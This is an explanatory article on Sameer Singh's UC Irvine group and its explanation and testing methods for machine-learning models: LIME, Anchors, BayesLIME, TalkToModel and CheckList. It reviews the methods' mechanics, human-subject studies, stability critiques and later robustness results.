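# Sameer Singh's UC Irvine group and the LIME and Anchors explanation methods

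## LIME: explaining one prediction with a simple model

Sameer Singh is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Irvine, where his group works on explaining and testing machine-learning models, especially models that process language. According to his UC Irvine profile, *Sameer Singh*, he earned a doctorate from the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, in 2014 and held a postdoctoral post at the University of Washington. At Washington, Singh, Marco Tulio Ribeiro (the first author) and Carlos Guestrin wrote the 2016 paper that introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The same three later proposed Anchors, which explains a prediction with a rule instead of a set of weights. Singh also worked on CheckList, a way of testing language models one ability at a time, and since 2022 he has helped study how a language model's training text affects its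 answers.

Envive's biography *Sameer Singh* also lists him as co-founder and chief technology officer of the company, which makes AI shopping assistants and used to be called Spiffy. Envive's undated interview, *Sameer Singh on the Future of AI in E-Commerce*, introduces him as a former professor. But UC Irvine still lists him on its faculty. In *Reinstate Sameer Singh 0001*, an April 2026 request to CSRankings, a site that ranks computer science departments, he wrote that faculty work takes most of his time.

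LIME explains classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes, such as reviews into positive and negative. Many people use classifiers only as black boxes, working with the inputs and outputs and ignoring what happens inside. They usually judge such a model by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on data set aside from the same source as the training data. Held-out accuracy doesn't show whether a model relies on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in the world. Because the held-out data come from the same source, the feature correlates with the right answer there too, and the model scores well.

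In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The posts came from 20 newsgroups, a widely used collection from online discussion groups. The classifier reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

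### How LIME works

A model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply near a single input. LIME fits a simple model there and presents it as the explanation. This explanation is local, meaning that it accounts for one prediction and is valid only for similar inputs. LIME is also model-agnostic, meaning that it works on any model, because it needs only the model's outputs.

LIME starts by describing the input in terms a person can follow. A text classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. LIME instead uses a row of ones and zeros, where 1 means a word is present and 0 means it is missing. For a photograph, the units are patches of similar pixels, and 0 means the patch is grayed out. This choice limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", whose labels no list of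 present and absent patches could explain.

LIME then makes perturbations, which are copies of the input with some words or patches removed at random, and collects the black-box model's score for each. It gives each copy a proximity weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original, so that closer copies count for more. The width, σ, controls how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

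Finally LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ exp(−D²/σ²) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The first part is a weighted squared error summed over the perturbations, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For each perturbation z, f(z) is the black-box model's score and g(z′) is the simple model's score, where z′ is z written as ones and zeros. In the 2016 paper, g is a linear model with one weight per word. The penalty is zero if at most K words have a nonzero weight and infinite otherwise, so the explanation can use no more than K words.

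Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalizes large weights, driving the weaker ones to exactly zero. As the penalty decreases, words enter the model. K-Lasso uses this to select K words, then refits their weights by least squares. With 5,000 perturbations, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop. For Inception, a large image network from Google, it took about ten minutes.

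LIME's weights and linear fit can be calculated by hand for the two-word review "not bad". Suppose a model's score for "positive" is 0.9 on "not bad", 0.3 on "not" alone, 0.1 on "bad" alone and 0.5 when neither word is there. If D² is the number of words removed and σ² is about 1.44, the four versions get weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The best linear fit (with a constant term) then gives "not" +0.47 and "bad" +0.27. If σ is huge, all four versions count equally, and the same fit gives +0.30 and +0.10.

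| Words kept | Model's score | Fitted score, nearer versions count more | Fitted score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| not | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Changing only the neighborhood, with the same model and the same review, cuts the weight of "bad" by more than half. The weight of "not" is positive in both fits, although "not" by itself lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.3. These positive weights aren't exactly mistakes, because deleting "not" from "not bad" lowers the score by 0.8. But the effect of each word depends on the other, and a linear model can't represent that dependence, so it spreads their joint effect over the separate words. A reader who took "+0.47" to mean that "not" generally raises this model's score would be wrong about most other reviews.

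One explanation also reveals little about a whole model, and reading thousands would take too long. The 2016 paper therefore adds SP-LIME (short for "submodular pick"), which chooses a few explanations to show. It runs LIME on every input in a set and gives each word an importance score, the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across the explanations. It then picks inputs one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet shown. Once the reader has seen an explanation that includes "Posting", a second one that includes only "Posting" adds nothing. This greedy method can miss the best selection, but the words it covers always have at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the highest possible total importance.

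### What happened when people saw the explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues first checked fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches what the model does. They trained two kinds of readable model, short linear models and decision trees, on book and DVD reviews. Each model could use at most ten words per prediction, so the important words were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is reassuring, but the decision trees are the more informative test, since LIME fits short linear models and ought to do well on models of the same kind.

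The newsgroups classifier was a more realistic problem. The researchers trained a second version on data with many of the spurious features removed by hand, then tested both versions on a new set of web pages, 819 about each of the two subjects.

| Classifier | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the worse classifier. In the experiment, crowd workers with no training in machine learning chose between the two after seeing both classifiers' explanations for six posts, with at most six words in each explanation. There were 100 workers for each way of producing the explanations. They were good at picking the better classifier, and best when SP-LIME had chosen the posts. They also did well with a cruder method, which removes the most influential words one by one until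 the prediction changes. So the experiment is stronger evidence for showing people which words a model relies on than for LIME's way of finding them.

In a follow-up, workers marked words that the original classifier ought to ignore, and the researchers retrained it without them. Ten people did the first round, which produced 10 classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of those, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 final classifiers. The three rounds leading to each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human time and, with SP-LIME, removed about 200 words. Accuracy on the web pages rose, though the workers didn't know those pages existed.

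In the best-known experiment, the authors trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The authors then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

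The researchers made this model bad on purpose, and they say so. They tested whether people can find a very simple planted fault when an explanation points at it. The fault was not one that someone had discovered in a working image classifier. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from students reconsidering their answers. I would not expect that to account for a jump from 12 to 25, but 27 students is a small sample.

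### The same prediction, different explanations

LIME can test every version of a two-word input. A 30-word review has more than a billion versions, and LIME samples only a few thousand, so two runs on the same review use different versions and may return different words. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" and left finding the right number of samples to future work.

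Zhang, Song and colleagues tested this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019). They built artificial data with eight features, in which a decision tree split the inputs into six regions and a different set of three features determined the outcome in each region. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. The chosen features varied from run to run, and in several regions LIME mostly returned the features that define the splits and missed the ones that mattered locally. When they drew the perturbations from a range ten times narrower in one such region, LIME found the right three features.

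They also found LIME to be stable on a model trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. All 50 runs returned the same features, including race and age. LIME's stability depends on the model and the data, and a user can easily check it by running LIME several times.

Repetition does not help with choosing the neighborhood, however. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived what LIME returns for tabular data when the black-box model is linear. With enough samples, the weights converge, and each feature's weight is proportional to its true effect. But the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the neighborhood's width, and at certain widths it is zero. Their example is the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, whose two features matter equally. At a width of 1, LIME gives them weights of about 11.4 and −4.1.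 At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappears from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg had no principled rule for choosing the width, and since the problem occurs even with a linear model, they expected it to be worse with complicated ones.

Their second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), extends the analysis to LIME's default settings. It confirms that LIME works well on linear models, but finds misleading artifacts for models that divide the inputs into regions, as decision trees do. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reaches a more favorable result for text, proving that the explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees.

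*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 variants of LIME, 20 of which aim to improve its stability. About half have no public code, and many have been compared only with the original LIME, so it is hard to say which repair works best.

Singh's group instead tried to measure the uncertainty. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), which Singh co-authored, treats the weights as unknown quantities to estimate from a limited sample. Its method, BayesLIME, returns a 95% credible interval for each weight, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. If the intervals for two features overlap heavily, the user knows not to rely on their ranking. The method also estimates how many more perturbations would narrow the intervals to a given width. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many perturbations in total.

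They checked the intervals by computing them from 100 perturbations and comparing them with the weights from 10,000. The intervals contained those weights between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time across tables, handwritten digits and photographs. They also reported explanations 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP, a related method that takes its proximity weights from game theory. The intervals probably contributed little to that gain, because BayesLIME's central estimates are the same as LIME's when both use the same perturbations. In this comparison, BayesLIME also chose its perturbations by querying the model where the explanation was least certain.

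This is a good answer to Zhang and colleagues' first complaint, about random sampling, but only a partial answer to Garreau and von Luxburg. The "true" weight in the check is whatever LIME would return with a very large sample at the same width. In the "not bad" example, BayesLIME would converge on +0.47 for "not" at one width and +0.30 at another, with equal confidence. Slack and colleagues note that a linear explanation may still fail where the model is highly non-linear.

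### Explain the black box, or replace it?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that explaining black-box models is the wrong goal for serious decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that an explanation of a black-box model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. She recommends using models that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules or a points score. She also disputed that such models are much less accurate, at least when the data is a table of meaningful variables.

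Ribeiro and colleagues had defended model-agnostic explanations three years earlier. They wrote that interpretable models give up some flexibility, accuracy or efficiency in exchange for clarity. One of their examples was a scoring method that Rudin had helped to develop, whose linear models of five to ten features may suit medicine but are no use for text. A model-agnostic method, they argued, lets developers use whatever model works best and compare very different models on the same terms. On errors in explanations, they asked only that an explanation be faithful to the model near the input in question, and they suggested showing users an estimate of how faithful it is.

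Rudin's point about error is correct. In the table for "not bad", even the better of the two fits gives 0.79 for the review it was meant to explain, while the model gives 0.9. How much this error matters depends on the use. A developer looking for stray header words can tolerate it, because the explanation only has to suggest where to look, and retraining will show whether the suspicion was right. A defendant who wants to know the reason for a risk score cannot check the explanation that way. Rudin's readable models also do well on data such as age and prior convictions, so anyone who prefers a black box there should have to justify it. Her case is weaker for text and photographs, since single pixels and long lists of word weights are not readable either.

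An outside auditor often has no such choice because they can see only the outputs of somebody else's model. Model-agnostic explanation seems well suited to this situation, but the model's owner may have something to hide. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack, Hilgard, Singh and two colleagues, showed that an owner can make the explanations of a discriminatory model look harmless. Slack and colleagues expected BayesLIME to share this weakness.

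## Anchors: rules that tell people when an explanation applies

A LIME explanation doesn't show which other inputs it applies to, so a reader may wrongly assume that a word has the same weight in another review, as with "not" in the "not bad" example. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin pointed out this fault in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), the same year they published LIME. They proposed judging explanations by how often people think they can predict the model's output, how often those predictions are right, and how much effort they take.

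Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced LIME's weights with if-then rules. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies and under which the model's prediction almost always stays the same, even if the rest of the input changes. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model predicts "positive". Someone who sees a review with only one of those words knows that the rule doesn't apply.

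### How the algorithm finds a rule

Let f be the black-box model, x the input and z a perturbation of x. A(z) = 1 means that z meets every condition of rule A. Two quantities describe the rule:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | A(z) = 1 )

cov(A) = P( A(z) = 1 )

Rule precision, prec(A), is the share of perturbations satisfying the rule on which the model gives the same prediction as for x. Coverage, cov(A), is the share of all perturbations that satisfy the rule. An anchor must hold for x and have a precision of at least τ, which the paper sets at 0.95. Nobody can check every perturbation, so the algorithm estimates precision from samples and looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that meet the threshold with confidence 1 − δ:

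maximize cov(A), subject to P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The model in the earlier example classified the two-word review "not bad" as positive, although it scored each word alone as negative. If a perturbation keeps each word half the time, the rule "not" has a precision of 0.5, because the prediction stays positive only when "bad" is also kept. The rule "bad" also has a precision of 0.5. The rule with both words has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25, so it is the anchor. A rule can require both words, whereas LIME had to split their joint effect between them.

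The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. At each step it must find the most precise candidate with as few queries to the model as possible. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull draws one perturbation that satisfies the rule. The pull wins if the model's prediction stays the same.

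An existing algorithm called KL-LUCB chooses which rules to sample. It keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each rule's precision. In each round it samples once from the rule with the highest estimated precision and once from whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is no more than a small tolerance (0.1 in the paper) above the first rule's lower bound. Without that tolerance the search would stall on "not bad", where the two one-word rules tie. If it is still unclear whether the best rule's precision reaches τ, the algorithm keeps sampling until it is clear.

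Adding the best condition each time can still lead to a poor rule, because early choices can't be undone. The method therefore uses beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates at each length instead of one. It returns the anchor with the greatest coverage among those it finds. It also drops any candidate that covers less than the best anchor so far, since adding conditions can't increase coverage. Each explanation in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes to generate.

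### What the 95% refers to

The precision guarantee holds for perturbations of one input, and these may be quite unlike the inputs a reader sees next. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, built a classifier that calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". When a review repeated "very" four times, the anchor included both words. When they added a fifth "very", the anchor no longer included "very".

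This happens because the software removes each occurrence of a word independently, with a probability of 1/2. At least one of four copies survives with probability 15/16, or 93.75%, which is below the threshold. With five copies, the probability is 31/32, or 96.9%, so "good" alone now qualifies. A reader who applied that rule to a review with "good" but no "very" would get the prediction wrong.

Lopardo and Garreau also tried a classifier that accepts reviews containing either "good" or both "not" and "bad". On a review with all three words, Anchors returned only "good", while LIME gave weight to all three. The anchor is correct, since "good" is enough, but it doesn't show that "not" and "bad" together would also have been enough.

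Part of this behavior comes from the software. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, noted that the default code for text looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage. It also replaces words with a placeholder, whereas the 2018 paper used similar words of the same part of speech. They proved that, for linear text classifiers, an idealized version of the method picks only words that favor the prediction, starting with the strongest.

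### Can people predict the model?

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin first simulated users on three tables of data: "adult" (whether a person earns over $50,000), "rcdv" (whether a released prisoner is arrested again) and "lending" (whether a loan goes bad). One simulated user applied each LIME explanation to every new case, while another applied anchors only where they held. With boosted trees on the adult data, the LIME user was right 81.0% of the time and the anchors user 96.2%. With a neural network on rcdv, the figures were 65.7% and 93.4%.

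A more careful simulated user applied LIME only when its predicted probability passed a threshold. The researchers tuned this threshold to match the anchors' precision, using the test answers, which no real user has. LIME then covered more cases than anchors in five of the nine combinations of data and model, so its weights do contain useful information about other inputs.

A single anchor often covers few cases, averaging 4.8% for boosted trees on the recidivism dataset rcdv. Ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half the cases. One anchor for that data predicted rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offenses whose crime was not against property. The authors concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

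They then tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students saw one or two explanations and predicted the model's output on ten new cases, answering "I don't know" unless they were very confident. The study also used a model that answers questions about photographs, with one explanation and 20 questions per photograph. Human precision is how often the students were right when they made a prediction.

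| Task and number of explanations | Human precision, LIME | Human precision, anchors | Cases attempted, LIME | Cases attempted, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, one | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| adult, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| rcdv, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| rcdv, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% |
| first photograph, one | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
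| second photograph, one | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

Multiplying precision by the share of cases attempted gives the share of all cases predicted correctly. After one explanation on the adult data, students with LIME made about 61 correct and 28 wrong predictions per 100 cases, while students with anchors made 43 correct and none wrong. Anchors prevented errors by making people more cautious, which also led to fewer correct predictions, a good tradeoff when a confident mistake would have serious consequences.

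Anchors did not always help. After one explanation on the rcdv dataset, precision was the same with both methods, and LIME users attempted more than twice as many cases. After two explanations on adult, both groups made about 8 errors per 100 cases, but LIME users got 71 right and anchor users 54. Each student saw LIME on one dataset and anchors on the other, so each figure comes from only about half of the 26 students, and some of these differences are probably noise. But students answered faster with anchors in all six comparisons (after one explanation on adult, they took 13 seconds instead of 28.5), and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors.

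Ribeiro and colleagues also described where anchors work poorly. Near a decision boundary, almost any change flips the prediction, so the rule has to specify nearly every feature. The model gave one person a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that case had nine conditions. The researchers suggested that LIME might be more useful there. Two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same new case, though the researchers expected this to be rare. Realistic perturbations are hard to make. For photographs, the researchers pasted another picture over everything outside the anchor, which produced images of beagles underwater and beagles with human bodies.

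### Independent tests

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested more strictly whether explanations help people predict a model's output. They studied LIME, Anchors and three other methods on film reviews and the adult data, with 32 undergraduates and 2,166 responses. They required an answer to every question and measured each person's accuracy before and after the explanations. They never tested people on inputs whose explanations those people had just seen, because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability and so reveals the answer. They also balanced the cases so that the model was wrong half the time, which meant people could not succeed by guessing the true label.

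In one task, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output on new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other, they saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. The table combines both tasks.

| Method and data | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% margin |
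|---|---|---|
| LIME, adult data | +11.3 | ±8.8 |
| Anchors, adult data | +5.0 | ±8.6 |
| LIME, film reviews | +1.0 | ±9.6 |
| Anchors, film reviews | +1.7 | ±9.4 |

Only LIME on the adult data gave a clear improvement. Hase and Bansal advise caution because the margins of error are wide. For example, the result for Anchors on the adult data is consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of 13 points.

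An anchor gives conditions that are enough for a prediction, but people also want to know what would change it. In one failure, the model classified a review as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet", which described the film. When that word was changed to "teary", the prediction flipped, but the anchor no longer applied and gave no help.

Hase and Bansal's result does not refute the 2018 study, because they required participants to answer every time. This removes the main benefit of an anchor, which is knowing when to abstain. They required answers because very narrow rules score well when participants can abstain. Both choices are reasonable. The 2018 study resembles the situation of a doctor who can ignore a model in doubtful cases, while the 2020 study is closer to that of someone who has to anticipate everything the model does.

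The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7, and the researchers found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. In a later talk, *Explainable Machine Learning in NLP*, Hase said, "People did not even realize the methods weren't helping". This is a reason to give less weight to the 21 students who preferred anchors.

More recent studies are larger, though neither compares the two methods directly. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed each of 438 people one of six kinds of display for a loan model that favored men. Comprehension scores were highest with the LIME display (41.2) and lowest with the Anchors display (23.0). But most of the score came from questions about which features mattered and in which direction, which LIME's bars show and an anchor mostly leaves out. All the displays also used the same feature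 order and values, taken from SHAP, so the study compared how explanations are drawn more than how they are computed.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people with decision trees and linear weights that described a whole model. In a mushroom classification task, people who could see the explanation correctly predicted the model's output 78.7% of the time with rules and 65.6% with weights. When the explanation was hidden, accuracy with rules fell to 63.9%. For wine quality, where the relationships were closer to linear, people working from memory did better with weights (72.3%) than with rules (63.9%). Rules seem to be easy to apply but hard to remember, which may have hurt anchors in Hase and Bansal's first task, where students also worked from memory. Anchors added 0.9 points in that task and 5.7 points in the task where students could see the explanation,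 although neither gain was statistically clear.

### Asking a model questions

A fixed explanation, whether a rule or a set of weights, also leaves follow-up questions unanswered. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022), which Singh co-wrote, presents a system that lets users ask these questions in plain English. A user can ask how important body mass index is to a diabetes prediction, then what would happen if glucose fell by ten, then the same for men over twenty.

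A language model translates each question into a small query language. The system runs the query on the classifier and puts the results into prewritten sentences, so the language model never makes up the answer. The best translator produced exactly the right query for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset.

TalkToModel also chooses which explanation to use. It runs LIME at four neighborhood widths, along with a version of SHAP, and then adds noise to the features that each explanation ranks highest. It keeps the explanation for which this noise changes the prediction most. This is a practical way to choose LIME's width, since there is no principled rule for doing so.

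Slack and colleagues compared the system with a popular point-and-click dashboard. The participants were 45 health workers, nearly all without machine-learning training, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each answered five questions with each tool.

| Group and tool | Questions answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Health workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
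| Professionals, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Professionals, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100.0% |

The median time per question fell from 159 to 76 seconds. Among the health workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future, compared with 54% of the professionals. One professional preferred to look at the data directly. These are large gains in finding information. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient, and an answer was correct if it matched what the tool had computed. The study did not test whether participants could then predict the model's output for a new patient.

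### Where local explanations stand now

Choosing among explanations is still difficult because there is no known correct one to compare them with. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran four methods, including LIME and SHAP, on one diabetes prediction and got four different explanations. They criticize tests that alter the top-ranked features and measure how the prediction changes, the kind of test TalkToModel uses to choose explanations. LIME and SHAP also work by altering features, so such a test has the same weaknesses.

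Their alternative, AXE, takes the features an explanation ranks highest and tries to recover the model's prediction from real cases with similar values of those features. They tested it on models built to hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP, using the attack Slack, Singh and colleagues had published. AXE scored the honest explanation above the misleading ones in all ten comparisons, while two tests based on altering features failed in half of their comparisons. One weakness of AXE is that a feature the model ignores can still predict its output well if it is correlated with one the model uses.

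Anchors' slowness is an easier problem to address. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, sped up the method by saving half-finished rules. For a new input, their method finds a similar earlier one, swaps the words in its saved rule for the closest words in the new input, and continues the search from there. When Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open language model, judged the sentiment of film reviews, the average time per explanation fell from 513 to 59 seconds. Average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, and the rules grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words on average.

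In that experiment, Llama is only a classifier that chooses between "positive" and "negative". Anchors needs a prediction that either stays the same or changes, and it isn't obvious what that would be for a long free-text answer. The 2018 Anchors paper explained single words in a translation and left explaining whole outputs to future work.

Some researchers study explanations that a language model writes about its own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design to them, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares them with feature weights put into words. Human studies are slow, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate model on each type of explanation to replace the human reader. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns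 that a language model in this role may not use the explanation, and its correct predictions would then not be evidence that the explanation would help a person.

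## CheckList: testing a language model one ability at a time

CheckList starts with a list of things a model should be able to do, whereas LIME and Anchors start with a prediction and work back to the words behind it. CheckList's approach comes from behavioral testing, which software engineers have long used to check programs. They state what a program should do, run it on inputs that check each statement, and compare the outputs with their expectations, without reading the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh, 2020) applied this method to models that process language.

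The usual alternative is a single accuracy figure on held-out data. The newsgroups classifier had already shown that this figure can be misleading, and even a reliable figure gives a developer little information about what to fix. A model that is right 93% of the time might make scattered mistakes, or it might fail on every sentence that ends with a negation.

### The grid and the templates

A CheckList user fills in a grid whose rows are abilities and whose columns are three types of test. The paper suggests ten abilities to start with: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos, named entities (such as people and places), fairness, time, negation, coreference (whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic.

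A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers. For example, a sentiment model should rate "The food is not poor" as positive or neutral. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the output. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should leave the sentiment the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the output in a certain direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. Invariance and directional tests mostly compare two outputs of the same model, so nobody has to label the inputs, and the researchers could use raw tweets. They ignored changes of 0.1 or less in the model's score.

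The test cases come from templates such as "I {NEGATION} {POSITIVE VERB} the {THING}." Filling the first slot with "didn't" and "can't say I", the second with "love" and "like", and the third with "food", "flight" and "service" yields 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all negative. Lists of 10, 20 and 50 entries would yield 10,000. To help fill the lists, the software uses a language model to suggest words for a gap. For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions include "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which the user sorts by sentiment.

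### What the tests found in 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to three tasks: judging sentiment, deciding whether two questions from Quora ask the same thing, and answering questions about a short passage. For sentiment, they tested paid services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa, two research models trained on film reviews. The table gives failure rates in percent, and its last row gives the research models' error rates on their benchmark, the standard test set of film reviews.

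| Sentiment test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
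| Errors on the benchmark | – | – | – | 7.3 | 5.2 |

About 18% of the benchmark's sentences contain a negation, and BERT was right on 91.5% of those. A developer who saw only that figure would not have expected BERT to fail 84.8% of tests where the negation comes at the end. Some of the other failures are less informative. For example, BERT failed 98.4% of tests such as "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral, but its training data had only positive and negative labels.

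The other two tasks gave similar results. On the Quora questions, BERT had 91.1% accuracy but failed 98% of the tests in which the two questions differed only in "before" and "after". A larger BERT scored 93.2 out of 100 on a standard reading test, yet it failed every case like "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor?" It also had a strong gender bias. When a passage described a man who was not a doctor and a woman who was, it wrongly picked the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time.

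### Do the tests help people find bugs?

The researchers then spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service in the table. The team already had benchmarks, including one for negation. Its members thought of about 30 tests, had time to run about 20, and found many bugs they hadn't known about. Some of their ideas were new to the researchers, such as "I wish it was good", where the negation is only implied. The session had no comparison group, and the researchers helped write the code.

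A second study compared three groups of six people. One group worked unaided, one received the list of abilities, and one received the list and the template tools. Eight of the 18 participants came from industry and ten from universities, and all had at least intermediate experience in language processing. Each participant had two hours to test BERT on the Quora task. They wrote only minimum functionality tests and rated each bug's severity from 1 to 5.

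| Average per person | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the full set of tools wrote more than twice as many tests as the unaided group and found almost three times as many bugs. Most of that gain in bugs came from the list alone, which is free to use. The unaided group never tested negation or time. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 bugs with the list alone and 6.2 with the full set of tools could easily be chance, but the difference between 2.2 unaided and 5.5 with the list is harder to dismiss. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, though a new person who rated the same bugs reached nearly the same totals.

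### How newer models do

The 2020 failure rates are now out of date. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues ran the published tests on 19 models trained for specific tasks, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. On the Quora task, every model was more than 89% accurate, but CheckList scores were as low as 51%. Larger models generally did better, until the improvement leveled off.

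For general-purpose language models, the evidence comes from new tests in the same style, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, altered 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions. On sentiment, without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 84% to 88% of the tests, depending on the ability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 74% to 90%. Both models did worst on negation in questions, at 66% and 60% respectively. But some of the negation tests look faulty. One changes "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "Would it be not uncommon", which means nearly the same thing, even though the study defines a negation test as one where the answer should reverse.

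In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted only cases where the model got the original question right. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated question 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Across all eight models, the range was 37% to 71%. A person might also answer "Madrid", assuming that the "not" was a slip, so some repeats may be attempts to be helpful. But Yoon and colleagues also looked inside four open models and found a mechanism that would produce real errors. Negation weakens the original answer and strengthens a leading alternative, but when the model is very confident in the original, the weakening isn't enough to change the answer.

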